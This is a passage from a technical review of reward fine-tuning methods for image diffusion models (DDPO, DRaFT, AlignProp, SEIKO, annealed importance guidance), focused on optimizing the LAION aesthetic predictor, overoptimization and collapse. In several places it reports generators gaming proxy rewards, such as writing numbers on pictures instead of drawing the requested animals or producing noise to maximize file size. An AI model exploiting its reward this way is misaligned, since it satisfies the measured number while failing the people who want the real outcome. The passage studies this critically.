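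All of these numbers are rough. A standard error printed as 0.03 could be anything from 0.025 to 0.035, which puts the KL divergence between 3.8 and 7.4 nats and the rarity of a 6.63 between one in 330 and one in 17,000. The assumption that scores are normally distributed is a larger worry, because fifty images are too few to show the shape of a tail that only one image in 1,500 reaches. If the base model occasionally produces a painting of a wolf, and paintings form a separate cluster of high scores, then a 6.63 is less rare and reaching it takes a smaller KL divergence. The assumption must also fail somewhere above 6.63, because the predictor's score has an upper limit, unlike a normal distribution. Clark and colleagues also report a bug in the original DDPO code for the aesthetic reward, which may have affected the wolf scores.

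### Why the wolf stays a wolf for a while

A generator trained on the aesthetic score without a KL penalty still draws wolves, which may seem odd if the unconstrained optimum is one picture for every prompt.

Part of the reason is that a policy-gradient method learns only from the images the generator produces, which at first depend on the base model. Suppose the base model produces a harbour for the prompt "wolf" once in a billion images. A run with 20,000 reward queries over 45 animal prompts scores about 440 images per prompt, so it will almost certainly never produce the harbour and can't reinforce it. DDPO also compares each score with the average for its own prompt, so a wolf image gains nothing from scoring higher than llama images. This affects the route training takes but doesn't change the best image for each prompt.

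Reward backpropagation follows the gradient of the score from the current picture, so it doesn't depend on a harbour appearing by chance. But the current picture shows a wolf, and the gradient describes only how small changes to that picture affect the score. Brighter light or looser brushwork may raise the score immediately, while pictures halfway between a wolf and a harbour may well score worse than either.

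Training is also short. In their smaller experiments, Clark and colleagues used 2,000 updates of four images each, or 8,000 images in all. Stopping early limits how far a model can move, much as a KL penalty does. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which language models trained with an explicit KL penalty reached a higher proxy reward than models trained without one at the same KL divergence, but no higher true reward. If this carries over to images, leaving out the penalty matters less than training for too long.

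Some runs restrict the weights as well. Clark's group trained only LoRA weights and used weight decay, which continually shrinks those weights towards zero and so pulls the generator back towards the base model. They found the decay helped slightly but wasn't essential. Black's group trained all the weights of the denoising network, so a small number of trainable weights can't explain why their images of wolves still showed wolves after training.

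If training roughly follows the tilted distributions from weak to strong, the style should change early and the subject should last until much later, when it may vanish quite suddenly. With the β of 0.066 from the wolf calculation, and assuming for simplicity that all wolf pictures have the same score and the harbour scores one point more, the tilt multiplies the harbour's odds by about 3.6 million. If the harbour started at one in a billion, it would still be under 1% of the output. Halving β raises the factor to about 13 trillion, and the harbour displaces nearly all the wolves. A painted wolf needs a much weaker tilt to become common, because the base model already produces one now and then. This order agrees with the sequence from photographs to artwork to one repeated picture, but nobody has shown that real runs follow the tilted distributions in this way.

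### Annealed Importance Guidance

Jena and colleagues propose changing how the trained generator makes images while keeping the training objective the same. They object to the KL penalty because it takes a lot of compute, with each of the eight settings they tried requiring 32 GPU-hours of training, and because it applies to every denoising step. Restraining the early steps preserves variety, but restraining the later ones also pulls the finish of the image, which the training was supposed to improve, back towards the base model.

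They make a similar complaint about LoRA scaling, which shrinks the trained LoRA weights. Jena's group show that the scaled weights optimize an objective that penalizes distance from the base model's weights. Their proof approximates the reward as a simple quadratic function of the weights around the trained model. Halving the weights requires this approximation to hold far from the trained model, so the result is better as an interpretation than as a guarantee.

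Annealed Importance Guidance, or AIG, combines the noise predictions of the two models, with weights that change during generation:

ε̂ = γ(t) · ε̂(base) + (1 − γ(t)) · ε̂(fine-tuned)

Generation starts at t = T and ends at t = 0. Jena's group give the base model a weight of γ(t) = 1 − ((T − t)/T)^p, which stays high for longer when p is larger. With p = 2, the setting in their user study, this weight is 100% at the start, 75% halfway through and zero at the end. The base model therefore sets the broad composition, and the fine-tuned model then moves the image towards a higher score.

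Jena's group illustrated the reasoning with a one-dimensional distribution that has two narrow peaks, at −1 and 1, adding noise to it in 1,000 steps. The reverse process could still end at either peak from a very noisy point, but it almost always ended at the nearer one from a point with little noise. A fine-tuned model that takes over late in the reverse process therefore can't easily bring all the samples to the same peak.

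In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL with DRaFT, using PickScore and HPSv2 as rewards. To measure variety, they generated 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts and compared the spread with the base model's. AIG gave a better combination of reward and variety than either the KL penalty or LoRA scaling for the models trained on PickScore, but its advantage was smaller for those trained on HPSv2. Of the two older remedies, LoRA scaling did better on PickScore and the KL penalty did better on HPSv2.

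In the user study, 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes comparing sets of nine images from AIG with sets from ordinary DRaFT. They favoured AIG for both variety and quality, and judged it no worse at matching the prompt. Weighting participants equally changed the results little. But the study did not compare AIG with the KL penalty or LoRA scaling, so the evidence that AIG beats those alternatives comes only from automatic measures.

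AIG works only if a high-scoring image exists close to each image the base model would have made. Jena's group think this usually holds for changes of style but may not hold for changes in the number or arrangement of objects, and they saw no significant improvement in prompt fidelity. AIG also requires predictions from two models at each step, which roughly doubles the computation per image.

They also didn't test AIG on the aesthetic predictor. AIG should suit a reward that ignores the prompt, because the base model would determine the subject of the image before the fine-tuned model had much influence. But the fine-tuned model controls the last steps, so if the reward gives high scores to a bad style, that style can still appear in the finished picture. On prompts for photographs, AIG's images matched the text less well than those from LoRA scaling, because they kept more of the cartoon-like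 style introduced by fine-tuning.

### Speed and human judgment

None of these formulas includes the number of reward queries. The proof by Jena's group applies equally to a run that collapses after 5,000 queries and one that would need five million. The wolf calculation gives a minimum distance from the base model for a given score, but the number of updates needed to reach that distance depends on the algorithm, the learning rate and the weights being trained.

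The formulas don't include human preference either. In each one, r is the number the predictor returns, and the mathematics would be the same if that number were unrelated to what people like. It would take human raters to find out whether people prefer the wolves that average 6.63 to those that average 5.95, and at what score they would start to prefer the earlier ones.

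## Policy-gradient training runs: DDPO and its reproductions

Black and colleagues published denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) in May 2023. Because it is a policy-gradient method, it uses only the predictor's scores, not its weights or gradients. DDPO raises the aesthetic score substantially within a few tens of thousands of reward queries.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Computing a policy gradient requires the probability of the generator's output. For a finished image, this probability can't be computed exactly, because that would mean summing over the countless routes by which the sampler could have reached it. Black and colleagues avoid this problem by treating generation as a sequence of 50 decisions. At each step, the generator takes the prompt, the step number and the current mixture xₜ, and its decision is the next, slightly cleaner mixture xₜ₋₁. The reward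 is zero until the last step, when the predictor scores the finished image.

The probability of a single decision is easy to compute. The network proposes a mean μ for the next mixture, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a known size ηₜ, so

log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖² / (2ηₜ²) + constant

Increasing this number moves the network's proposal towards the mixture the sampler happened to draw. If a picture of a wolf scores well, training moves all 50 proposals slightly towards the draws that produced it, and if it scores badly, training moves them away. The method can't identify which of the 50 draws made the picture good, so it relies on averaging over many images. Updates from draws that had no effect on the score point in random directions and mostly cancel out. This is a large part of why DDPO needs so many more images than DRaFT, which follows the gradient of the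 score itself.

### The two gradients and the clipping

The simpler version of DDPO uses the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE:

g = E[ Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x₀, c) ]

The "score" in this name is a statistical term for the gradient of a log-probability and is unrelated to the aesthetic score. The formula is correct only for images that the current weights produced. Each update changes the weights, so the program then has to discard the batch and generate a new one.

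The other version gets several updates out of each batch by correcting for the change in the weights. If p_old is the model that generated the images, the correction is the ratio

ρₜ = p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

and the importance-sampling estimator multiplies each term by it:

g = E[ Σₜ ρₜ · ∇ log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x₀, c) ]

This becomes unreliable when the two models differ too much. Black and colleagues therefore borrow the clipping rule from PPO. With A for the reward after normalization, each step contributes

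min( ρₜA, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where the clip function limits ρₜ to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose an image scored above average. Once the probability of one of its steps has risen by a factor of 1 + ε, that step stops contributing to the gradient, so training has no reason to push it further in that round. Black's group set ε to 0.0001, which is very small by the standards of reinforcement learning, where 0.1 or 0.2 is common.

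Clipping restrains how far the model moves in each round, but not over the whole run. At the start of the next round, the updated model becomes the new p_old and the probability ratio starts again from 1, so small steps can add up to any amount of drift. A KL penalty measures the distance from the base model, so it gets stronger as the generator drifts.

Each round uses 256 images. The score-function version makes one update from them, and the importance-sampling version splits them into four groups of 64 and makes one update from each. A run of 50,000 reward queries therefore has about 195 rounds and, with importance sampling, about 780 updates. The importance-sampling version did slightly better in the experiments, probably because of the extra updates. Both did clearly better than reward-weighted regression, an older approach that keeps the ordinary denoising loss but weights high-scoring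 images more heavily.

When Black and colleagues used classifier-free guidance but trained only the prediction made with the prompt, performance fell rapidly after the first round. They suspect that each update left the guidance weight badly calibrated for the changed model, so the next round learned from worse images. Training the combined, guided prediction fixed the problem. They demonstrated this on reward-weighted regression, but the reasoning applies to any method that alternates between generating images and training on them.

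### Normalizing the scores for each prompt

DDPO does not use the raw aesthetic score. For each prompt it keeps a running mean m and a running standard deviation s of the scores so far, and trains on

A = (r − m) / s

Subtracting the mean keeps wolves from competing with llamas, as the previous section explained.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters for collapse because it keeps up the pressure to prefer one image over another even as their scores converge. The base model's scores for "wolf" have a standard deviation of about 0.21, so a wolf that scores 0.21 above average gets A = 1. If the wolves look much alike later in training and the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.02, a wolf that scores only 0.02 above average also gets A = 1. A difference too small for anyone to see can therefore still drive the updates.

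DDPO seems to need the normalization. Deng (2024), in *PRDP*, ran DDPO on the same 45 animal prompts with and without it, using the preference model HPSv2 as the reward, and concluded that normalization is key to DDPO's stability. DDPO failed on a set of about 100,000 prompts, and Deng thinks the likely cause is that each prompt comes up too rarely for a running mean to be useful.

### The aesthetic run

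In the aesthetic experiment with the 45 animal names, 50,000 queries come to about 1,100 images per animal. Black and colleagues took about four hours to generate and train on all 50,000 images, using a pod of TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips.

In the first version of the DDPO paper, Black and colleagues describe the images as changing from naturalistic to stylized line drawings. The look also spread beyond the training prompts. They tracked the average score on 38 other animals and on 50 ordinary objects, such as a toaster, a chair and a coffee cup. The gain carried over very well to the new animals and less well to the objects. Black and colleagues see this as a benefit, because a short list of prompts can improve a model broadly. Side effects can carry over too, so that a generator fine-tuned on animals also draws a toaster partly in the style that the predictor rewarded for animals.

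The predictor may not be the only cause of the shift towards artwork. In another experiment, Black and colleagues rewarded the generator for matching prompts such as "a bear washing dishes", and nearly all the images became more cartoon-like, although nothing in that reward favoured cartoons. Their explanation is that bears washing dishes appear far more often in children's books than in photographs, so the generator changes the style to get the content right. That can't explain drawings of llamas, since photographs of llamas are plentiful, but it does show that a change of style alone isn't enough to reveal what a reward favours.

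Black's group also compared DDPO with universal guidance, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged and steers each image during sampling. At every step, it makes a rough estimate of the finished image and uses the predictor's gradient to adjust the noisy image toward a higher score. For the prompt "wolf", universal guidance raised the mean score from the base model's 5.95 to 6.14, while DDPO reached 6.63. Guidance achieved a little over a quarter of DDPO's gain and took almost two minutes per image, compared with four seconds for the fine-tuned model.

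This comparison is weaker than it appears because it covers one prompt and uses guidance settings recommended for style transfer. A search for better settings might have narrowed the gap. The scores also don't measure how varied each set of wolves was. Guidance steers each image individually, starting from its own noise, whereas DDPO changes the generator for all seeds at once, so a higher average from DDPO could easily come with more repetition.

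### Stopping before the images got worse

Black and colleagues knew that too much training ruins the images. In the first version of the paper, they called their evidence on overoptimization preliminary and left a rigorous analysis to future work. In the later version, they relied on the hand-picked checkpoints described in the background section.

The DDPO paper's two published examples of exploitation both involve other rewards, so they don't show how the aesthetic predictor fails. In one, the generator wrote numbers on its pictures instead of drawing the requested number of animals. The other rewarded larger compressed image files, and the generator eventually stopped producing recognizable content and made high-frequency noise, which compresses badly.

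Picking checkpoints by eye is a reasonable way to get a good model, but it seriously weakens the run as evidence about the reward, because it removes the part where the score stops tracking image quality. The stopping point also depends on what the viewer counts as deterioration. Someone checking for melted faces would stop at a different point from someone checking whether all the wolves face left, and a viewer who sees only one image per prompt couldn't notice that the wolves all face the same way.

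The closest thing to a measurement of overoptimization comes from a test that used ImageReward as the reward and the aesthetic predictor for evaluation. Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA on four prompts: "a green colored rabbit", "four wolves in the park", "a dog and a cat" and "a dog on the moon". Within 25,000 queries, the aesthetic score dropped for one of them, the wolves prompt. They call this significant overoptimization, but neither severe nor unreasonably fast, and they show high-quality images from the model at 20,000 queries.

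The drop may not mean the pictures got worse. ImageReward's score depends on the prompt, so a picture can score higher for showing all four wolves, while a picture crowded with wolves might get a lower aesthetic score than a portrait of one. If so, the generator was following the prompt better. The steady scores on the other three prompts don't guarantee that those pictures stayed as good either, because the predictor scored the clean image higher in only 42% of the pairs that Hong's group tested.

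The number of queries doesn't transfer well to the aesthetic run. With four prompts, 25,000 queries give 6,250 images per prompt, more than five times as many as each animal got from 50,000 queries. The test also measures how reliable the aesthetic predictor remains when training optimizes something else. Training on the predictor itself tests it much more severely, because the model is then rewarded for every error that raises the score.

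### A bug in the first results

The first published results for the aesthetic reward came from code with a bug. The bug came to light after Black (2023) released *ddpo-pytorch*, a second implementation that, unlike the original research code, runs on ordinary graphics cards. In July 2023 the GitHub user seashell123 tried to repeat the aesthetic experiment with it on a single card, keeping the 256 images per round. *reproducing the aesthetic experiment* (seashell123, 2023) reports a run that started at an aesthetic score of about 5.5, already above the score of about 5.1 where the paper's curve ended. The images also showed no sign of the line drawings.

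A gap at the start can't come from training, since both runs are then scoring images from the nearly unchanged base model. Black replied in the thread that the two implementations gave different scores to the same images. He traced the difference to the CLIP embedding, so the mistake was in the input to the predictor's linear formula. He added that the line drawings could be reproduced only on TPUs, where the original code ran.

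The missing line drawings are more informative than the low scores. DDPO normalizes the scores for each prompt, so a bug that only lowered every score by the same amount, or shrunk them all by the same factor, would have left the values of A and the training unchanged. It would have affected the score curve but not the pictures. Since the pictures differed too, the original code may have ranked images differently from the real predictor, although other differences between the two programs could also have changed the style. Either way, line drawings from a buggy run shouldn't count as evidence of which images the LAION predictor scores highly.

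Clark and colleagues got corrected results from the DDPO team for their comparison. With the bug fixed, DDPO reaches 7.4 after 50,000 queries. The 5.1 comes from the buggy code, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure an improvement in the method. The wolf scores in the later version of the paper probably come from corrected code, since even the base model's 5.95 is well above the end of the old curve.

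In the later version of their paper, Black and colleagues still report a change from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings, so the shift towards artwork doesn't depend on the line drawings. But the first version's images for the LAION predictor came from a faulty run, so they are poor evidence of the look that the predictor produces.

The faulty run looked normal. The average score rose and the pictures took on a consistent style, as they should when training works. The generator did learn to raise the number that the code returned, but that number was wrong, and the error isn't visible in a plot of the number against the query count.

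### Animals without legs

In the same month, iScienceLuvr (2023) also reimplemented DDPO from scratch, trained on the aesthetic score, and posted before-and-after pictures on social media with a rising reward curve. Someone replied that the tuned model seemed to have mostly eliminated legs, and joked that legs must not be very aesthetic. Another thought the new pictures looked a lot like LAION's dataset.

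This remark describes a few posted images and includes no count, but it is useful because the reward curve doesn't show missing legs, and a picture of a horse's head still matches the prompt "horse".

The model may leave out legs because Stable Diffusion often draws them badly, or because the predictor scores portraits higher and portraits cut the legs off. The second explanation seems more likely, because the predictor mostly misses defects such as duplicated limbs and gives fairly high scores to painted portraits. A simple test would be to crop pictures of whole animals to the head and shoulders and see whether their scores go up.

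### SEIKO: higher scores from fewer queries

By 2024, researchers were trying to reach high scores with fewer queries. Uehara and colleagues designed SEIKO for cases where each score is expensive to obtain, such as laboratory experiments or human ratings. They used the aesthetic predictor as a stand-in for such a source and allowed 15,360 queries, split into four rounds of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192.

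In each round, SEIKO generates images and has the predictor score them. It then trains its own substitute model, r̂, to imitate the predictor, along with a bonus, ĝ, which is larger for kinds of images it has seen little of. Finally, it fine-tunes the generator on the substitute without any further queries. The objective in round i is

E[ r̂(x) + ĝ(x) ] − α · KL(p ‖ p₀) − β · KL(p ‖ pᵢ₋₁)

with one penalty for leaving the base model p₀ and another for leaving the previous round's model pᵢ₋₁. Its exact solution extends the tilted distribution of the ordinary KL penalty:

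pᵢ(x) ∝ exp( (r̂(x) + ĝ(x)) / (α + β) ) · pᵢ₋₁(x)^(β/(α+β)) · p₀(x)^(α/(α+β))

When β is zero, only the base model remains and the formula reduces to the earlier one. In theory, an image that the base model can never produce keeps a probability of zero through every round. Uehara's group hope this will keep the generator's images natural-looking.

They tested SEIKO with two kinds of bonus. "UCB" computes the uncertainty from a linear model, and "bootstrap" trains several substitutes on resampled data.

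| Method, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| SEIKO, UCB bonus | 8.17 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap bonus | 7.77 |
| Substitute trained once, on base-model images | 7.22 |
| SEIKO without the bonus or the previous-round penalty | 6.24 |
| Online PPO (DDPO code with a KL penalty) | 6.13 |
| Guidance | 5.78 |

The results are average aesthetic scores minus 0.00001 times the KL divergence from the base model. A divergence of 1,000 nats would lower them by only 0.01, so they are effectively aesthetic scores and would barely reflect how far the generator had moved.

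SEIKO's lead over online PPO is large, but the comparison favors SEIKO. Uehara and colleagues count only queries to the real predictor, so SEIKO can fine-tune against its substitute without limit and without adding to the count. It can also follow the substitute's gradient, which PPO doesn't do. The query budget is also small for PPO, at less than a third of the 50,000 queries DDPO used to reach a score of 7.4. These advantages would be fair with a real human rater, since ratings cost money, but the LAION predictor costs almost nothing to run.

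SEIKO also shows that query counts are a poor guide to how far a generator has been optimized. It reached an aesthetic score of 8.17 with 15,360 queries, while DDPO reached 7.4 with 50,000. A rule such as "stop after 20,000 queries" would therefore have to be set separately for each algorithm.

In the row for the substitute trained once, the generator maximized an imitation of the predictor that had learned only from the base model's pictures. It ended almost a full point below SEIKO on the real predictor, probably because the imitation was wrong about pictures unlike those it had learned from. SEIKO avoids this by correcting the imitation against the real predictor each round. The aesthetic predictor is itself an imitation of human ratings, and these experiments collect no new ratings to correct it.

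Uehara's group use aesthetic scores to compare the paper's sample images for the prompt "cheetah". In their protein and molecule experiments, they also measured how much the samples differed from each other, but for images they report only the score. The aesthetic score of 8.17 could therefore come from many different cheetahs or from a few. No people rated the images.

### What curves and chosen samples can prove

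A rising reward curve is good evidence that an optimizer works. When several methods use the same scorer, base model and prompts, comparing their curves can also show which method raises the score with the fewest queries. That was the main question for Black's group and for Uehara's. But an average score doesn't show whether the images still vary.

Sample pictures could settle that question, but not in the form papers usually show them. Black and colleagues show rows of images for the same prompt and seed at different stages of training. These rows are good for seeing how the style changes, but each contains only one seed, so they can't reveal whether different seeds have collapsed to the same image.

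Chosen samples also show only that the model can make such a picture, not how often it does. Even a random sample has to include more pictures than most figures show. If one picture in ten has a serious defect, nine random pictures will all be clean 39% of the time. It takes 59 clean pictures in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below 5%, and that calculation is valid only if no bad picture was replaced with a better one.

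Later policy-gradient papers often add measures of prompt fidelity and variety. For the 2023 runs, it would have helped a lot just to generate images for "wolf" from the same 60 seeds every 5,000 queries, with the checkpoints fixed in advance, and print all of them. Readers could then have seen when the wolves started to look alike.

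## Reward-gradient training runs: DRaFT and AlignProp

DDPO learns from the predictor's scores alone. In September 2023, four months after DDPO appeared, Clark and colleagues published Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), which also uses the predictor's gradient. DRaFT reaches the same aesthetic scores as DDPO with far fewer images. Clark's group kept training until the images collapsed.

### From the score back to the weights

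DRaFT repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt and some starting noise, and run all 50 denoising steps with the current LoRA weights.
2. Decode the result into pixels and score it with the predictor.
3. Calculate how the score would change with each pixel, and carry this back through the decoder and the last K denoising steps to the LoRA weights.
4. Change the LoRA weights slightly in the direction that raises the score.

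With the DDIM sampler, the final image is a deterministic function of the weights, the prompt and the starting noise, so the chain rule applies.

Backpropagation normally needs the intermediate values of every layer at every denoising step, and storing them all would take far too much memory. DRaFT uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only the input to each denoising step and recomputes the other values during the backward pass.

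Clark and colleagues use the name DRaFT-K for the version that backpropagates through the last K sampling steps. DRaFT-50 backpropagates through the whole 50-step process. DRaFT-1 treats the noisy image entering the last step as a fixed input, so the gradient leaves out the weights' effect on that image.

### Why one step worked best

DRaFT-50 learned less from each image than DRaFT-1, even though DRaFT-50 computes the exact gradient of the objective and DRaFT-1 computes it through only one of the 50 sampling steps where the weights affect the image.

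The likely reason is in the chain rule. Each DDIM step computes

xₜ₋₁ = aₜxₜ + bₜε̂(xₜ)

where aₜ and bₜ are numbers fixed by the noise schedule. On its way back through this step, the gradient gets multiplied by the matrix

Jₜ = aₜI + bₜ ∂ε̂/∂xₜ

where I is the identity matrix. To reach the first denoising step, the gradient has to pass through 49 such matrices. If each one made it 10% longer, it would arrive about 107 times as long as it started. Clark and colleagues found that the gradients do explode as K increases. For K above 30, they are also nearly at right angles to the DRaFT-1 gradient, so the two versions push the weights in almost unrelated directions.

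Clipping, which limits the length of the gradient, gives further evidence. DRaFT-50 trained much better with a strict limit than with a loose one, but it still didn't catch up with DRaFT-1, which trained almost identically at limits from 0.001 to 1,000.

On the aesthetic score, performance fell as K rose above 10. Clark's group give exact figures for another reward, the preference model HPSv2, after 10,000 updates:

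| Method | Mean HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, no fine-tuning | 0.270 |
| DRaFT-50 | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-30 | 0.312 |
| DRaFT-10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |

DRaFT-5 scored slightly higher than DRaFT-1 here, but it needs more computation per update. K = 1 gave the best reward for the compute.

The gradient from one step can change the whole picture because the generator uses the same LoRA weights at all 50 steps. Clark and colleagues checked this by using the base model for most of the process and switching on the LoRA weights only near the end. The pictures changed substantially only when the LoRA weights were active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps, and using them early mattered too. DRaFT-1 therefore affects more than fine detail, even though it trains on the final step, and truncation alone doesn't protect the variety of compositions.

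The low-variance version, DRaFT-LV, computes several gradients from each generated image. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished image to return it to the noise level of the last step, denoises it again in one step and scores the result. Clark's group do this twice per image and add the gradients to the original one, which cancels some of the randomness. The extra work is small beside the 50 steps needed to make the image, so DRaFT-LV used about 10% more compute than DRaFT-1, and it learned about twice as fast. It also calls the predictor three times per generated image, which matters when comparing query counts.

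### The aesthetic run

The aesthetic experiment used the 45 animal names and took about an hour and a half on four TPU chips. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. DDPO needed 50,000 queries to reach its corrected score of 7.4. If the comparison counts queries to that score, DRaFT needed fewer than 250, or fewer than six images per animal.

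The pictures improved at first and later collapsed into near-copies, but it is hard to say when. In the published figure, Clark and colleagues label the base model's images with a score of 5.4, and a label of 7 comes just before the word "collapsed". The 7 may be the score of the collapsed pictures or of an earlier stage. An earlier stage seems more likely, because DRaFT apparently passed 7 within a few hundred queries and Clark and colleagues describe the collapse as coming "eventually". The figure therefore supports a collapse at 7 or above, but not an exact score. The run ended after 8,000 images, so the pictures collapsed within that many, perhaps far sooner.

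Clark and colleagues also tried to raise the score by searching for a better prompt instead of training the model. The best prompt they found described "a stunning beautiful oil painting" of the animal, with cinematic lighting and golden-hour light. Because the base model was unchanged, this suggests that the predictor scores painted animals higher even before a generator is trained against it. The lighting may also have raised the score, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the painting style. Still, the result makes it less likely that fine-tuned models produce artwork only because that style is easy for them to reach.

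### Dropout in the predictor

Clark and colleagues first tried to prevent the collapse with dropout in the aesthetic predictor. Even a rate of 0.95 failed, which makes sense because dropout leaves the average score of a linear predictor unchanged.

Dropout doesn't change the average gradient either. With a dropout rate of p, each unit gets multiplied by 0 with probability p and by 1/(1 − p) otherwise, which averages to 1. Let M₁, M₂ and M₃ be the matrices that apply these random factors after the first three layers. For one random draw, the gradient of the score with respect to the CLIP embedding is

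W₅W₄M₃W₃M₂W₂M₁W₁

The three random matrices are independent and each averages to the identity, so the product averages to W₅W₄W₃W₂W₁, which is w, the same direction as without dropout.

A single draw can be very far from w. If all three layers use a dropout rate of 0.95, about 51 of the 1,024 units survive in the first, 6 of 128 in the second and 3 of 64 in the third. About 4% of the time none of the 64 survives, and the gradient is zero. These errors largely cancel over hundreds of updates. The optimizer and the clipping both rescale each gradient, so the average update won't be exactly the same as without dropout, but neither rewards variety.

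This calculation assumes that Clark's group used the linear version of the predictor, which has no activation functions. They describe the predictor only as a "feedforward neural network" on top of CLIP, and the Hugging Face copy of LAION's repository contains weights for both a linear and a ReLU version. The linear version is more likely, because pyiqa loads it by default and the scorer for Flow-GRPO, a later training program, has the same layers with no activations (GitFront, *aesthetic scorer*). With the ReLU version, dropout would change the average score somewhat, but the average would still be a fixed function of a single image, so the proof by Jena and colleagues would still apply.

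### A reward for being different

Clark and colleagues next added a reward for differences between images in a batch, which increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score. They tried measuring difference by the distance between pixel values and by LPIPS, and neither worked well.

How they paired the images may be part of the problem. To save computation, they compared each batch with itself in reverse order, so in a batch of four, the first image is compared with the fourth and the second with the third. If the program draws prompts at random from the 45 animals, only about one pair in 45 shows the same animal. The term therefore mostly rewarded differences between animals, not variety among images of the same animal. A generator that produced one fixed picture per animal could score well on it. Comparing images from several seeds for the same prompt would have better tested whether such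 a term can preserve variety.

The overly stylized images from the LPIPS version are less surprising, since strong colours and textures are an easy way to make two pictures look different.

### Scaling down the LoRA weights

In a separate experiment, Clark and colleagues compared three ways of limiting overoptimization. They trained a generator on HPSv2, then scored its images with PickScore, which was not used in training. If the HPSv2 score rises and the PickScore doesn't, the generator has probably learned something specific to HPSv2.

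The three options were to multiply the trained LoRA weights by a constant below 1, use an earlier checkpoint, or train with a KL penalty. Scaling the LoRA weights worked best, and it also lets a user try many settings after one training run.

There are three reasons not to rely on this result for the aesthetic score. The test didn't include the aesthetic predictor. HPSv2 and PickScore are both versions of the same CLIP model, fine-tuned on people's choices between images, so they may share errors that this test can't detect. The KL penalty was computed only at the last denoising step, while the early steps largely determine the composition. In the later comparison by Jena's group, the better of the two methods depended on the reward.

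### Detail when the prompt asks for a simple drawing

In a longer training run, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a weighted sum of three rewards, with weights of 10 for PickScore, 2 for HPSv2 and 0.05 for the aesthetic score. The resulting model lost some prompt fidelity, sometimes applying the detailed look it had learned when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

The problem can't be attributed to the aesthetic predictor alone. Its weight of 0.05 doesn't show how much it contributed, because the gradients of the three rewards differ greatly in size and Clark et al. chose the weights by looking at samples. In an appendix, they attribute the problem to fine-tuning on preferences in general. PickScore and HPSv2 both take the prompt into account, so even rewards that depend on the prompt can push the model toward a style that overrides it.

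The same model followed other prompts better. It almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the base model did so less than half the time. A model can therefore get better at following a prompt's content while getting worse at following its style, and an average over many prompts could hide the decline in style. Clark's group multiplied this model's LoRA weights by 0.75 to reduce overfitting in the samples they published from it.

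### AlignProp: a random number of steps

*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, October 2023) introduced a similar method called AlignProp. It also trains LoRA weights and uses gradient checkpointing, which together cut the memory needed for full backpropagation from about 1 terabyte to 15 gigabytes.

Prabhudesai's group report that full backpropagation led to collapse within two epochs, with the generator producing the same image whatever the prompt, and they don't name the reward. That output is theoretically optimal for a reward that ignores the prompt, such as the aesthetic score, but exploding gradients can also ruin a generator under any reward.

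AlignProp avoids this by drawing K at random between 0 and 50 for each update. The last denoising steps then contribute to nearly every update, while the first contributes to only about one in 50. The early steps, whose gradients are most likely to explode, still influence training, but on average much less than under full backpropagation.

The two groups disagree about how well K = 1 works. With HPSv2 as the reward, Prabhudesai and colleagues got 3.30 with a random K, 3.14 with K = 10 and 2.91 with K = 1. They report ten times the usual HPSv2 score, so Clark's 0.347 for DRaFT-1 would be 3.47 on this scale, above AlignProp's best result. The prompts and the length of training differed, so this doesn't show that DRaFT-1 is better, but it does suggest that K = 1 can do much better than it did in the AlignProp group's run. Wu, Hao and colleagues, who developed DRTune, later found that training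 the early steps is crucial for rewards that depend on low-level features of the image, so the best K may depend on the reward. DRTune reaches the early steps by stopping the gradient at the input of the denoising network, which removes the ∂ε̂/∂xₜ term from each matrix Jₜ.

For the aesthetic score, Prabhudesai and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50 animal names and tested it on others:

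| Method | Aesthetic score, training animals | Aesthetic score, new animals |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.73 | 5.64 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 6.21 | 6.04 |
| DDPO | 7.18 | 6.82 |
| AlignProp | 8.94 | 8.71 |

These are averages after 100 epochs. But Prabhudesai's group write in an appendix that they stop aesthetic training at the seventh epoch, because the aesthetic reward doesn't depend on the prompt and raising it past a certain score can make images match their prompts less well. The two statements can't describe the same model. In a separate experiment on mixing LoRA weights, their aesthetic model scores only 7.13, which would fit an earlier checkpoint. The 8.94 probably comes from a model trained far past the point where they thought prompt fidelity was at risk, and the published pictures may come from a different checkpoint.

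The AlignProp paper also reports that AlignProp is 25 times as data-efficient as DDPO, and that it reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, against about 23 hours for DDPO. The base model already scores 2.74 on the training prompts and AlignProp eventually reached 3.30, so the timing comparison covers only the first small part of the improvement.

### The AlignProp rater study

Prabhudesai and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare AlignProp with three alternatives. Raters saw two images from each method for the same prompt and judged which image quality looked better and which image was more consistent with the text. The generators had been trained on the human-preference reward, so the study provides no evidence about pictures optimized for the aesthetic score.

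| AlignProp compared with | Preferred AlignProp for quality | Preferred AlignProp for matching the text |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.2% | 65.6% |
| ReFL | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| DDPO | 82.4% | 63.6% |

ReFL is an older gradient method that scores a rough one-step estimate of the image instead of the finished one.

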